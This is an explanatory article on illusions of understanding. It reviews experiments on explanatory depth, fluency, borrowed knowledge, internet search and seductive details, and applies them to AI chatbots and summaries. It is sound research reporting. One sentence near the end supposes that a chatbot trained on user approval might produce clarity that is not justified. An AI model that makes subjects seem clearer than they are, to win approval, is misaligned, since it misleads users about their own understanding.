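# Illusions of understanding from AI summaries and explanations

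## What is an illusion of understanding?

A person has an illusion of understanding when they believe they understand something better than they do. Psychologists have studied this error for more than twenty years, mostly with household objects (such as zippers and toilets), natural phenomena and public policies. Researchers now study it in connection with AI systems that summarise documents and answer questions in fluent prose. They take many of their methods from the earlier research, along with some of those methods' weaknesses.

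The zipper is the usual example. Most adults use one every day and would say they know how it works, but when asked to write down the mechanism, they tend to stop at "you pull the tab and the teeth lock together". The teeth lock because a Y-shaped channel in the slider brings the two rows together at an angle, so that the nub on each tooth slips into a hollow in the tooth opposite. When the slider moves down, a wedge inside it forces the rows apart again. People who can't explain this never knew it, and they had no reason to notice until someone asked. Waytz (2017), in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, makes the same point with a refrigerator. Most people in the street would claim to understand one, but asking them for a step-by-step explanation would mostly produce "silence or stammering".

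### Actual understanding, felt understanding and the gap between them

Actual understanding is a person's ability to explain how something works, predict what will happen in a new case, and spot errors in someone else's account, all without help. Felt understanding is how well the person believes they understand, which researchers usually measure with self-ratings. Calibration is how closely a person's confidence matches their performance. Someone who expects to get six out of ten questions right and gets six is well calibrated. Someone who expects two and gets two is also well calibrated, and has no illusion of understanding despite knowing very little.

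Philosophers of science have long worried about the feeling of understanding, because scientists rely on it too. Trout, in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argues that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation, yet it drives people's judgements of which explanations to accept. Trout attributes the feeling partly to overconfidence and hindsight bias. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding*, likewise distinguishes understanding from the sense of understanding and holds that people often have one without the other.

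A person has an illusion of understanding when they mistake an incomplete explanation for a complete one. Incompleteness alone is not an illusion, since nobody understands anything completely. Heck (2026) makes this point about science in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, arguing that every explanation leaves out some causes because the causes of any event are too many to list. An engineer who understands a brake's hydraulics, and knows that they don't understand the metallurgy of its disc, has an incomplete explanation but an accurate opinion of it.

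Actual and felt understanding can change separately, so four combinations of changes are possible. Suppose a student expects to score 5 out of 10 on a test about how vaccines work, and does score 5. The student then studies new material, predicts their score on a second, equally difficult test, and takes it.

| What changes | Score | Predicted score | Prediction minus score | Illusion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
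| Actual and felt both rise | 7 | 7 | 0 | No |
| Actual rises, felt falls | 7 | 4 | −3 | No: the student is underconfident |
| Actual falls, felt rises | 3 | 7 | +4 | Yes |
| Actual and felt both fall | 3 | 3 | 0 | No: the student knows less and is aware of it |

In the rows where both numbers move the same way, whether there is an illusion depends on how far each one moves. If the student's test score had risen from 5 to 7 while the prediction rose from 5 to 9, the student would have learned something but also acquired a two-point illusion. If the score had fallen to 3 and the prediction only to 4, the student would have a one-point illusion despite feeling less sure than before.

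People have an illusion of understanding when they think they understand something better than they do. Reading a summary rarely reduces what they know unless the summary is wrong, so a "fall" in understanding usually means that they learned less than they would have another way. Suppose readers of a summary score 6 on a test and readers of the full chapter score 8. If the summary readers predicted a 6, they know how much they learned, and reading the summary may have been a sensible way to save an hour. They have an illusion of understanding if they predicted an 8. An experimenter who records only test scores or only self-ratings cannot tell whether there is an illusion.

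Writers on AI sometimes use "illusion of understanding" for the impression that a chatbot understands what it is writing about. That would be a mistake about the machine, whereas psychologists use the term for a person's mistake about their own understanding. A person can make either mistake without the other.

### Rozenblit and Keil's experiments

Modern research on the illusion starts with *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), by the Yale psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil. They coined the term "illusion of explanatory depth" for the illusion of understanding how things work, and designed the procedure that nearly all later researchers have copied or adapted.

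Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with a crossbow as the example. Sample explanations and pictures showed what a 1, a 4 and a 7 would look like. Project Syndicate's *Is Ignorance Bliss?* describes a 7 as the equivalent of a perfectly detailed mental blueprint and a 1 as little more than a vague image. Without this training, a participant could reasonably rate their understanding of zippers a 6 because they have never failed to close one.

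*Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of who is most prone to the illusion, lists the tasks that came next. Participants rated their understanding of 48 items, including can openers and zippers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of these, in which a causal chain had to connect each step to the next. Straight after writing, they rated their understanding again. Next they were asked a diagnostic question that they could answer correctly only if they understood the mechanism. For a zipper, it might be why the teeth hold when someone pulls the two sides apart but separate when the slider comes down. Finally, they read an expert's explanation and gave a last rating on the same scale. Wilson reused the procedure in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* and asked for an explanation with no gaps, "in one continuous chain from start to finish".

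Participants are told nothing new between the first rating and the one that follows the writing. If the rating drops, the cause must be something that happened while they were trying to explain.

People's ratings of their own understanding did drop after they tried to explain a device, by an amount that depended on the device. In an earlier sample of 51 people from Wilson's laboratory, the drop in Cohen's d was 0.37 for can openers, 0.65 for piano keys, 0.67 for zippers and 0.83 for car ignitions, while a fifth device showed no reliable drop. Cohen's d divides an average change by the spread of the data, and psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In raw points, the drop is less dramatic than popular retellings suggest. The averages in Wilson's first experiment imply that ratings of explained devices fell from about 4.1 to about 3.6. People went from thinking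 they were halfway to a thorough understanding to thinking they were somewhat short of halfway.

Rozenblit and Keil also tested other kinds of knowledge: facts such as national capitals, narratives such as the plots of films, and procedures such as how to cook pasta. Ratings for these fell little or not at all. If people were boastful in general, or if any hard question lowered their confidence, ratings for capitals should have fallen along with those for can openers.

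### Why mechanisms in particular?

Rozenblit and Keil offered several fairly compatible explanations. One is that laypeople rarely have to give a full explanation of the things they think they understand, so they have little reason to doubt themselves, while teachers, writers and other professional explainers discover gaps in their own understanding more often. Ordinary life does test people on facts and stories. When somebody asks them for the capital of Norway or how a film ended, they find out whether they know the answer.

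Checking whether someone understands a mechanism has no clear end, unlike checking whether they know a capital city, because each part of the mechanism has a mechanism of its own. Nobody can say in advance what a complete explanation would contain, so people can easily stop early and assume they have finished checking.

People also confuse knowing what something does with knowing how it works. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, an experiment on learning from online videos, describes the error as assuming that understanding what can be observed also means understanding the mechanism underneath. A driver who knows that the pedal works the brakes and that pressing it stops the car may feel that they know how brakes work. Finally, visible parts can lead people to overestimate what they know from memory. A person looking at a bicycle can work out a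 good deal about it, and may then believe they already knew what they have just seen.

Rozenblit and Keil thought the illusion might have a use as well as being a defect. Every explanation can be followed by a deeper one, so a curious person who never felt they had understood enough would never stop asking. That seems right for zippers, but it is less reassuring when someone has to act on the details they stopped short of learning.

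*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* offers a rival account of the high first rating. Someone who asks "how does this work?" while struggling to pair a phone with a speaker wants instructions, not a lecture on short-range radio. So when an experimenter asks people how well they understand how a zipper works, some may answer an easier question, about how to use one, and answer it correctly. The paper treats this confusion as one source of overconfidence. On this view, ratings later drop partly because people are answering a different question. The crossbow training ought to limit the confusion, though it probably does not eliminate it. Whether to call what remains an illusion is partly a matter of taste. A person who confuses knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works is mistaken about their own knowledge, but the mistake is milder than wrongly believing they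 could draw the parts.

Later researchers have found the effect in children and in both novice and expert adults, and in how people understand mental disorders, history and economics. Researchers have also studied how access to other people's knowledge, including through internet search, inflates the feeling of understanding.

### From can openers to carbon markets

Public policies are harder to inspect than appliances. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) recruited 198 US residents online and had them rate their understanding of six policies, including sanctions on Iran, a single-payer health system, a flat tax and a cap-and-trade scheme for carbon emissions. Participants then explained the mechanisms by which two of the policies worked. After this, their average rating of their own understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45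 on a seven-point scale, with declines for all six policies.

Besides extending the 2002 finding to a new subject, Fernbach and colleagues made the bolder claim that losing the illusion makes people's politics more moderate. They measured extremity from 0 to 3, as the distance between a person's position and the midpoint of the scale. Among the 87 participants who stated their positions both before and after explaining, average extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28. But people might state a milder opinion because they are embarrassed by the poor explanation they have just written. To guard against this, the researchers had the remaining 111 participants state a position only after explaining, and their average was even lower, at 1.19.

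The second experiment asked some participants to explain how a policy would work and others to list their reasons for supporting or opposing it, to separate the effect of explaining from that of thinking hard. The explainers' sense of understanding fell more, and only they became more moderate. Fernbach and colleagues suggest this is because a reason can rest on a value, hearsay or a general principle, none of which requires knowing how the policy produces its results. In a third experiment, participants could give a 20-cent bonus to an advocacy group. Among those with the strongest initial positions, people who had explained the mechanism were less likely to donate than people who had listed reasons.

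That result has not held up. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated the second experiment twice, with 306 and 405 participants, and the third once, with 343. They registered their plans in advance, and each sample was roughly three or more times the size of the original. Participants again reported less understanding after trying to explain, but their positions and their favouritism towards their own political side did not change. FORRT's replication record for *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, part of an atlas that tracks repeat studies, lists a second failure, by Walker and colleagues in 2023. According to FORRT's summary, they found the reverse of the original claim, with positions more extreme when citizens articulated their understanding of a policy.

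*I know that I know nothing* (Voelkel and colleagues, 2018) tested a related idea, that exposing the illusion might reduce people's prejudice against groups whose views differ from their own. Among 492 participants, felt understanding fell by about a quarter of a point in those who explained mechanisms and did not reliably change in those who gave reasons. Prejudice did not change. However, about 41 per cent of the people assigned to explain mechanisms quit before the end, against 25 per cent of those assigned to give reasons. Writing out how a policy works is unpleasant, and those who quit may well have been the ones with the least to write. If so, the measured fall in felt understanding would be too small. Either way, the dropouts left the two groups less closely matched than random assignment had made them.

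FORRT's label of "failed" applies to the claim about moderation, not to the drop in felt understanding, which appeared in the original study, in Crawford and Ruscio's replications and in Voelkel and colleagues' main experiment. But that drop does not lead to a change in what people want. Somebody can discover that they have no idea how a carbon market sets a price and still favour one because they care about the climate and trust the people who proposed it. Showing people the limits of their understanding may improve their calibration without changing their decisions.

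### Explaining a zipper lowers confidence about speedometers

The usual account of the drop in self-rated understanding is that trying to explain something reveals gaps in what a person knows. Someone explaining how a zipper works gets stuck at the teeth, realizes they are missing something, and lowers their rating. If that were the only cause, explaining a zipper should lower their rating only for zippers.

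Explaining one thing can lower people's ratings of how well they understand other things. Meyers and colleagues (2023) had participants explain a single item and then re-rate their understanding of that item and five others. Ratings fell for the unexplained items too, and in a further experiment, explaining devices lowered ratings for natural phenomena. Meyers tested this further in six preregistered experiments for a doctoral thesis at the University of Waterloo, *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding* (2024). People reported understanding speedometers less well after explaining helicopters or zippers. This drop is unlikely to come from discovering specific gaps in knowledge, since thinking about a zipper does not show people what they do not know about speedometers.

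In Wilson's first experiment, 69 students rated their understanding of twelve devices, explained six of them, and then re-rated all twelve. Initial ratings were level across the two sets, but her averages imply a drop of roughly half a point for the devices students had explained and nine-tenths of a point for those they had not. Part of the difference may come from the order of events, since students re-rated each explained device immediately but re-rated the others only after attempting all six explanations, when their confidence had presumably fallen. Even so, the larger drop for unexplained devices is hard to reconcile with the idea that ratings fall because people have found specific gaps in their understanding.

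People who find they can't explain how a zipper works may also lower their rating of how well they understand speedometers, for either of two reasons. They may sensibly infer from their mistake about zippers that they are poor judges of their own mechanical knowledge, in which case lowering the other rating would make it more accurate. Or failing at anything may make people feel less clever for a while, whatever they actually know. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by checking whether people also lower their ratings for mechanisms they do understand, since a sensible correction should leave those ratings mostly unchanged.

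In the model Meyers arrives at, failing to explain something has two temporary effects. It makes people recognise gaps in their knowledge of that thing, and it makes them feel less knowledgeable about most other things. The best support for keeping the first effect comes from explanation quality. Meyers used ChatGPT to score participants' explanations and compared the scores with how well participants had thought they understood the item. The larger the gap between the two, the more their ratings fell, but only for the item they had explained. Wilson's data also support the first effect, though less consistently. In both of her experiments, students who judged their explanations less complete had larger drops in their rated understanding of those devices. The number of causal links in an explanation, as counted by research assistants, was clearly related to the drop only in the first experiment.

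The thesis also casts doubt on the sharp contrast between mechanisms and other kinds of knowledge. Participants showed the illusion for the plots of familiar films, contrary to Rozenblit and Keil's 2002 results, but not for common procedures, which agrees with them. When Meyers added procedures to a design that had previously produced the illusion, however, it disappeared altogether. It is not clear why. Including a few tasks that people can easily describe may be enough to restore their confidence, in which case the rating of any one item depends on the other items in the study.

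Illusions of understanding are hard to measure because explaining something can also lower people's confidence in general. If people rate their understanding of a zipper half a point lower after trying to explain it, the drop combines what they discovered about their grasp of zippers with this general loss of confidence. It shows that they came to think their first rating was too high, but not how much too high it was.

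### Could it all be regression to the mean?

A standard objection to research on overconfidence is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by less extreme ones for purely statistical reasons. Suppose a hundred people each consistently think their understanding of zippers is a 4, but they rate it carelessly, so that a random half report 5 and the other half report 3. If the fifty who reported 5 rate themselves again just as carelessly, their new ratings will average 4, a point lower, even though none of them has changed their mind.

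Regression to the mean could account for some patterns in this literature. If an experimenter chose for explanation only the items that a participant had rated highly, the next ratings would fall even without an illusion. Regression would also contribute to any finding that the people with the highest first ratings fell the most. A similar dispute surrounds the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill at a task to overrate their performance. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* accepts that regression produces some of that effect and notes that researchers still disagree about how much. Meyers's result on explanation quality may have a small degree of the same problem. If the gap between belief and performance and the drop in ratings are both calculated from the first rating, a participant who happened to rate themselves carelessly high would show a large gap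 and a large drop, and the two would correlate to some extent through noise alone.

Regression cannot easily lower the average of a whole group when nobody has selected it for high ratings. In the example, the ratings of the fifty people who reported 3 will rise to 4 as the others' ratings fall, so the average of the hundred stays the same. Fernbach and colleagues assigned policies to participants at random and counted everyone's ratings, and the average still fell.

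The comparisons between conditions are stronger evidence. As Wilson points out, Rozenblit and Keil's participants first rated their understanding of facts and procedures about as highly as their understanding of mechanisms, but their ratings for facts and procedures then barely changed. Regression to the mean would have affected all three similarly. It also can't explain why, in experiments by Fernbach and colleagues and by Voelkel and colleagues, felt understanding fell further among people who explained a policy than among people who listed their reasons for liking it.

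Wilson's second experiment is a more direct test, but it is less decisive than she thinks. About a week after explaining a set of devices, 133 students returned and rated their understanding of them again. Their ratings had risen slightly but were still well below their starting level. Wilson takes this as a refutation of the regression account because she expects regression would have raised the ratings again. It is not clear that it would. Ratings that had fallen to their natural average through regression would stay there, so both accounts predict low ratings a week later. The result does show that the lowered self-assessment can last for days, which is slightly at odds with Meyers's word "temporarily".

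A harder problem is that some of the drop occurs even when people explain nothing. Meyers and colleagues had a control group copy out an explanation someone else had written, and felt understanding fell in that group too, though less than among people who wrote their own. Johnson and colleagues (2016) found a similar, smaller fall when people only reflected on whether they could explain a device. Copying may show people details they did not know existed, and reflecting may involve a partial attempt to explain, so neither group is a pure baseline. Still, the drop due to explaining itself is the difference between the groups, which is smaller than the total drop among people who explained.

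Most of these problems come from using one self-rating to judge another. A researcher can compare belief with performance directly by asking people to predict their score on a task before they do it, as in the example of the student and the vaccines test.

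## Why do clear explanations and easy access feel like understanding?

People cannot directly inspect their own understanding, so they infer it from signs such as how easily they followed an explanation or how quickly they could find one. These signs sometimes mislead them. Psychologists and philosophers have proposed four ways this happens. People may take easy reading as proof of learning, mistake other people's knowledge for their own, find an explanation more satisfying because of details that explain nothing, or stop asking questions once a subject feels clear. All four could happen at once, but they imply different effects of AI on how well people think they understand things.

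### Mistaking ease for learning

Psychologists use the term "fluency" for how easily someone takes in a text or explanation. A reader who gets through a page about vaccines without rereading a sentence may conclude that they have learned the material and could explain it tomorrow. This is often a fair guess, since familiar subjects are easier to read about. It goes wrong when the page is easy for another reason, such as a good writer having put the steps in the right order. The reader has then followed an explanation without trying to produce one.

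In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (2013), Shana Carpenter and three colleagues tested the effect of smooth delivery with two videos of about a minute each. The same instructor gave the same scripted explanation of a scientific concept in both. In one she faced the camera and spoke smoothly without notes, and in the other she hunched over a desk, read aloud and stumbled over her words. Students gave the smooth version an average rating of 4.2 out of 5 and the halting version 1.5. Those who watched the halting version predicted fairly accurately how much they would remember, while those who watched the smooth one expected to recall roughly twice as much as they did. The smooth delivery made students feel they had learned more, although both groups remembered about the same amount.

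Much smaller changes can have a similar effect. In *The Effect of Instructor Fluency on Students’ Perceptions of Instructors*, Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which students expected to remember more when the type was larger or easier to read, or when a picture accompanied a description of a scientific phenomenon, but they did not remember more. Students also tend to feel more confident after repeating something many times in a row than after spreading the repetitions out, even when they have just done better by spreading them out. Immediate repetition makes the material come to mind easily for a few minutes, and students mistake this ease for lasting knowledge.

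Ease might make people confident directly, or people might be confident because they believe that easy material is better remembered. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Perceptual Fluency Affects Judgments of Learning Non-analytically and Analytically*, conclude that both happen. The difference matters in practice because an instructor can correct a false belief by explaining that it is false, but a gut response may persist after the explanation.

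The effect of fluency looks less dependable when the material is more like a real lesson. Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues used a 22-minute animated lecture on signal detection theory, which describes how people distinguish a faint signal from noise. The versions differed only in the voice of the instructor, whom students never saw. In the first experiment, students predicted a score of 62 per cent whichever voice they had heard. They scored 66 per cent after the fluent voice and 65 per cent after the halting one, so neither group was overconfident on average. The researchers had expected something like this, because slides and animations give students more to judge by than the speaker's manner. In a later experiment with a test the next day, however, students who based their confidence on the instructor were more likely to be overconfident if they had heard the fluent one.

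Attempts to repeat the one-minute experiment have had mixed results. Wilford, Kurpad and colleagues (2020) ran three experiments in which the fluent lecturer generally raised students' predictions, as before, but also improved what they remembered (*Lecturer fluency can impact students' judgments of learning and actual learning performance*). Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues found that fluency raised students' confidence but did not improve their learning (*Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*). Witherby and Carpenter (2022) found that a fluent online lecture could bias students' perceptions of their learning without affecting how much they learned. Fluency raises confidence in most of these studies, but it creates an illusion only when learning doesn't keep up, and the studies differ on whether it does.

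### A physics class that felt worse and worked better

Students can also make the opposite mistake and take effort as a sign that they are learning badly. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, tested this in two introductory physics courses at Harvard. They randomly divided the students into two groups. In a class on static equilibrium, one group listened to a polished lecture while the other tried to solve the problems in small teams before the instructor explained the answers. The groups swapped methods in the next class, on fluids. Everyone received the same handouts and worked solutions, so the methods differed only in whether students attempted the problems first.

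At the end of each class, the 149 students rated how far they agreed with statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class". They then took a 12-question test, written by a member of the team who had not seen the teaching materials. After the active class, students rated their own learning 0.56 standard deviations lower than after the lecture, but their test scores were 0.46 standard deviations higher. If both measures follow a bell curve, an average student in the active class scored higher than about two-thirds of the lecture group, but rated their own learning lower than about seven in ten of that group did.

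The students did not predict their scores, so the experiment cannot show that those in the lecture overestimated how much they had learned. It does show that students who chose between the two kinds of class by how much they seemed to be learning would have chosen the less effective one.

Deslauriers and colleagues think fluency is one of three causes, along with novices' general difficulty in judging their own learning and students' inexperience with classes that make them struggle. In interviews, 15 of 17 students called the active classes disjointed compared with the lectures, and 14 mentioned frustration and confusion. Students who agreed more strongly that "the instructor was effective at teaching" also felt they had learned more, by about half a standard deviation. Once the researchers took this rating into account, the type of class made no further difference to how much students felt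 they had learned. They treat the rating as a measure of fluency because students in further interviews said they understood the statement to mean clear, organised and smooth teaching. That seems a bit generous, because the feeling of learning could also affect the rating, since a student who feels they have learned nothing has an obvious reason to mark the teacher down.

The error may be correctable. Near the start of another course, an instructor spent 20 minutes explaining that a smooth lecture can mislead students about how much they are learning. At the end of the semester, more than 65 per cent of students said they felt more positive about the effectiveness of active learning. There was no comparison group, so it is hard to know how much the talk contributed.

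If fluency causes illusions of understanding, chatbots should cause many of them, because they can write smooth, orderly prose about almost any subject, however messy. A student who struggles with a textbook chapter on tax law learns that tax law is hard, which a student who reads a chatbot's five-paragraph version may not realise. Chatbot answers also resemble the one-minute video more than the 22-minute lecture, because they are usually short and give the reader little besides fluency to judge by. But nothing in this account is specific to AI, so a well-written encyclopaedia entry should mislead people just as much.

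### Counting other people's knowledge as your own

People rely mostly on knowledge that other people have. A patient can take an antibiotic sensibly without knowing any pharmacology, because the doctor and the pharmacist know some. Psychologists call a group that shares expertise like this a community of knowledge. Its members need to keep track of who knows what, and they may do so badly. Someone who knows that an explanation exists and that they could get it may come to feel that they already understand it.

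Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb tested whether this happens even when people receive no explanation, in *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* (2016). They briefly described made-up natural phenomena, including a glowing rock and a weather system that produces helium rain, and told participants either that scientists understood the phenomenon or that they did not. Brown University's *Believing that others understand helps us feel that we do* (2016) gives the results of all four experiments. In the first, 69 people rated their own understanding on a seven-point scale. The average was low in both cases, but higher when scientists supposedly understood the phenomenon (2.42) than when they did not (1.79).

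The gap might arise because people who hear that nobody understands something have good reason to give themselves the lowest rating, and not because the other group inflates its ratings. The second experiment, with 106 participants, addresses this possibility. Some participants read that scientists understood the phenomenon but that the government was keeping the explanation secret. The average rating was 1.93 when the scientists could share what they knew, 1.77 when they could not, and 1.63 when they did not understand the phenomenon. Modesty about things nobody knows cannot explain why people felt they understood less when scientists knew the explanation but couldn't share it. Sloman and Rabb report that the effect does not occur under secrecy, but the average for secret knowledge is about halfway between the other two, so it may be safer to say that the effect shrinks.

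The remaining experiments tested other explanations for the effect. People might claim to understand something because they would be embarrassed not to, or they might be rating how understandable it is in general. If so, describing the phenomena as easy or hard should have changed the effect, but it made no difference among 244 participants. In the last experiment, the researchers shortened the descriptions and reminded 257 people that a description is not an explanation. The gap narrowed to a fifth of a point but remained. Fullerton, Sloman and Chan, in *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*, then tested the idea in China and got the result they had predicted. The effect seems real but small. However, these experiments are very sparse, and people have much more understanding to borrow when an actual explanation is within reach.

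### Searching the internet

In *Searching for Explanations* (2015), a set of nine experiments, Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil had some participants look up the answers to questions such as how a zipper works, while others answered without going online. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated things, such as how tornadoes form, without any help. Those who had searched rated themselves higher, even though looking up zippers gave them no reason to know more about tornadoes. This is roughly the reverse of Meyers's finding that people who try to explain a zipper become less sure about speedometers.

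In one version of the experiment, the comparison group read the same explanations that the searchers had found, and the searchers still rated themselves higher. The effect also appeared when the researchers filtered the search engine so that it returned nothing useful. It did not appear for questions about people's own lives, which a search engine could not have answered. Fisher and colleagues concluded that searching leads people to mistake access to information for knowledge in their own heads.

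Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, replicated the central finding. Across four experiments, people who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain more highly than people who only read the same explanations. *Searching for Information in the Digital Age*, a dissertation with nine experiments on explanations, translations and word searches, concludes that the effect of searching varies with the cues people have while they search. Speed may be one such cue. Hamilton and Qi, in *Search Fluency Mistaken for Understanding*, argue that when a search engine delivers answers instantly, users attribute the ease of the search to their own knowledge. If so, the search effect comes partly from fluency in finding the text rather than in reading it.

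Similarly, Fisher and Daniel Oppenheimer found in *Harder Than You Think* (2021) that people who had received outside help with a task became overconfident about what they could do alone. Help hides how difficult the task would have been without it. For example, someone who has only done crosswords with a friend supplying an occasional letter doesn't know how long they would be stuck alone.

On the borrowing account, people should feel they understand more when they think the AI understands more and when they expect to have access to it. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, note that enthusiasts often portray AI as understanding more deeply than any person does. If Sloman and Rabb are right, that portrayal could raise users' opinion of their own understanding, whether or not it is accurate.

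People may also find it harder to notice what they have borrowed from a chatbot than from a search engine. A search result usually leads to a page with another person's name on it, whereas someone working with a chatbot asks a question, objects to part of the answer, requests a simpler version, and ends up with a text they helped to shape. Kim, Yu and Yi (2026) argue in *The LLM Fallacy* that this makes the two contributions hard to separate, and that users then take the result as evidence of their own competence. They say this happens even when the output is correct, since the mistake is about who did the work. Their paper is theoretical and reports no experiment. In *Self-Evaluation in AI-Assisted Cognition*, another conceptual paper, Maier (2026) agrees that a polished product can mislead people about their own ability, but expects that whether AI makes self-assessment better or worse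 depends on how people use it. Those who use AI to check and criticise their own reasoning might judge themselves more accurately than before.

### Details that explain nothing

Irrelevant neuroscience can make an explanation more satisfying. Deena Weisberg and colleagues showed this in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008). They described psychological findings such as the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. Participants then read either a good explanation or a bad one. The good explanation was that people have trouble setting aside what they know when they imagine someone else's point of view. The bad one was the circular claim that people misjudge what others know because they make mistakes when judging it. Half of the explanations also mentioned that brain scans implicated circuits in the frontal lobe,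 which added nothing to the argument.

The 81 participants without any training in the field rated how satisfying the explanations were on a scale from −3 to +3. They gave the bad explanations an average of −0.73, which rose to +0.16 when the irrelevant neuroscience was added. The good explanations averaged about 0.9 with or without it, so the neuroscience mainly raised the ratings of the bad ones. It also misled students taking a course in cognitive neuroscience, but not experts.

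In *The Seductive Allure Is a Reductive Allure* (2016), Emily Hopkins, Weisberg and Jordan Taylor tested whether this effect was specific to neuroscience by adding irrelevant information to explanations in several sciences, such as chemistry to an explanation in biology. People preferred the explanations that referred to smaller parts or more basic processes, even when these were irrelevant to the argument. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* describes a related case, in which a tautology seems insightful because the writer has framed it in reductionist terms. Messeri and Crockett cite experiments in which people also preferred quantitative explanations, and they point out that people who feel they understand such explanations do not always understand them.

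McCabe and Castel reported a related and more famous finding, that articles were more convincing with a picture of a brain next to them. According to Lumen Learning's *The Replication Crisis*, a textbook unit on repeating experiments, other researchers tried to reproduce this ten times and got a statistically significant effect only once. These results count against the persuasive power of brain pictures, but not against that of irrelevant neuroscience in the text, which several other groups have found to raise ratings.

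These findings don't directly show an illusion of understanding as defined here, because Weisberg and colleagues asked people how satisfying the explanations were, not how well they understood the phenomena. But spotting errors in someone else's account is part of actual understanding, and the novices became worse at rejecting circular explanations when neuroscience was added. A person who accepts a circular explanation as satisfying will probably think they have understood what it claims to explain.

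Technical detail can make an explanation more appealing even though it makes it less fluent. A mention of frontal lobe circuitry makes a sentence longer and harder to read, so a reader who judged only by ease should like the explanation less. With AI, both effects could occur at once, since a user can ask for an explanation that is simple yet full of technical terms and percentages. Adding such details to a chatbot's answer should make people more satisfied with it, even if the details are irrelevant, and the effect should be largest for weak answers. Experts should be harder to impress, but people usually ask for explanations of subjects they aren't experts in.

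### When people stop asking

"The Seductions of Clarity" (2021), by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, focuses more on what people do once they feel they understand something than on how that feeling arises. Nobody has time to investigate everything, so people need some rule for deciding when they have looked into a matter enough. Nguyen thinks they use the feeling of clarity: they keep investigating while they are confused and move on when things seem clear. This works as long as the feeling usually comes from understanding. If something else produces it, they stop too early and miss flaws that more investigation would have revealed.

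Nguyen asks how somebody could fake the feeling of understanding. People who understand a subject can sort new cases easily, see connections, generate explanations and pass them on. A manipulator therefore needs a system of thought that makes all of this feel easy. Nguyen's two main examples are conspiracy theories and the simple numerical targets of bureaucracies. A believer in a conspiracy theory can explain within seconds how the plotters arranged almost any event. Numerical targets let people compare and justify things quickly, but leave a lot out. People who invent such systems have an advantage over people trying to describe the world, because their account does not have to fit the facts.

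J. D. Trout's 2002 paper on the sense of understanding, discussed earlier, supports part of this with an argument about scientists. Once people know an outcome, hindsight makes it look inevitable, so an explanation can seem obviously right even when a different outcome would have been just as easy to explain. Trout adds that the history of science is full of counterfeit understanding. Physicians who attributed fevers to an imbalance of bodily fluids could explain nearly every patient's fever, and presumably felt they understood fevers well.

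*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives a more everyday example. People who first noticed that they could see through glass may have been satisfied with the explanation that glass is transparent, although the best current explanation involves quantum theory. The essay also suggests that this shouldn't alarm us too much, because a scientist who stops at a useful explanation may simply be getting on with the work.

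The main reply to Trout and Nguyen is that the feeling of understanding can be a good sign of actual understanding even though it is sometimes wrong. Someone who ignored it altogether would have to test themselves on everything they read. Stephen Grimm, in *Reliability and the Sense of Understanding* (2009), argues that the feeling can be fairly reliable when a person's background beliefs are accurate. Some of the experiments above also suggest this. In the 22-minute lecture study, students who predicted higher scores tended to get them, with a correlation of 0.40 in the fluent group and 0.34 in the other. In the Harvard classes, the feeling of having learned tracked test scores more closely among students who already knew more physics. *High fluency can improve recognition sensitivity based on learned metacognitive expectations* describes fluency as a potentially valuable guide to what a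 person knows or will remember.

Grimm's condition is hard to meet with AI, because people often ask chatbots about subjects they know little about, where their background beliefs are least likely to be accurate. If Nguyen is right, a clear answer will lead them to ask fewer questions and check fewer sources, especially if it makes the subject seem clearer than it is. This can happen without anyone intending it, since a company that trains a chatbot on users' approval might reward clarity whether or not it is justified. But chatbots also make it very easy to ask another question. Someone who would never have gone back to the library may well type "but why?", so a test of Nguyen's idea would have to count how often people ask such follow-up questions.

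### Telling fluency from borrowing

Chatbots are both easy to read and easy to access, so comparing people who use one with people who don't can't show whether fluency or borrowing causes the illusion of understanding. Researchers have to vary one while holding the other constant. If fluency is the cause, the same text should mislead readers equally whether they believe it came from a textbook, a teacher or a machine. If borrowing is the cause, the source should matter, because people can only borrow from a source they think is knowledgeable and accessible.

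| What the experimenter changes | Felt understanding if fluency is responsible | Felt understanding if borrowing is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| The named source of an identical text | Stays the same | Rises with how knowledgeable and available the source seems |
| The prose, with the same facts and source | Falls when the prose is clumsy | Stays about the same |
| Whether readers expect to keep access to the source | Stays the same | Falls when they expect to lose it |
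| Whether people search for the text or receive it | Stays the same, unless the search itself feels easy | Rises when they search |

Existing experiments show that neither account can explain everything. The students in the one-minute videos heard the same words from the same instructor, so they could borrow the same person's knowledge, but their predictions still differed. In the experiments by Fisher and colleagues and by Eliseev and Marsh, searchers and readers had the same explanations, so the prose cannot be why the searchers felt more able. It is still unclear how much each account explains when people learn from AI. Researchers have since run the comparison in the table's first row with a chatbot.

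Finding no difference in that comparison would be hard to interpret. Readers might see a textbook and a chatbot as equally good sources to borrow from, in which case the borrowing account would also predict no difference. Or they might read more carefully when they believe a machine wrote the text, and so learn more from it. An experimenter would need to ask readers how knowledgeable and available they think each source is, and compare their predicted scores with their actual ones.

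## What do AI summaries leave out or change?

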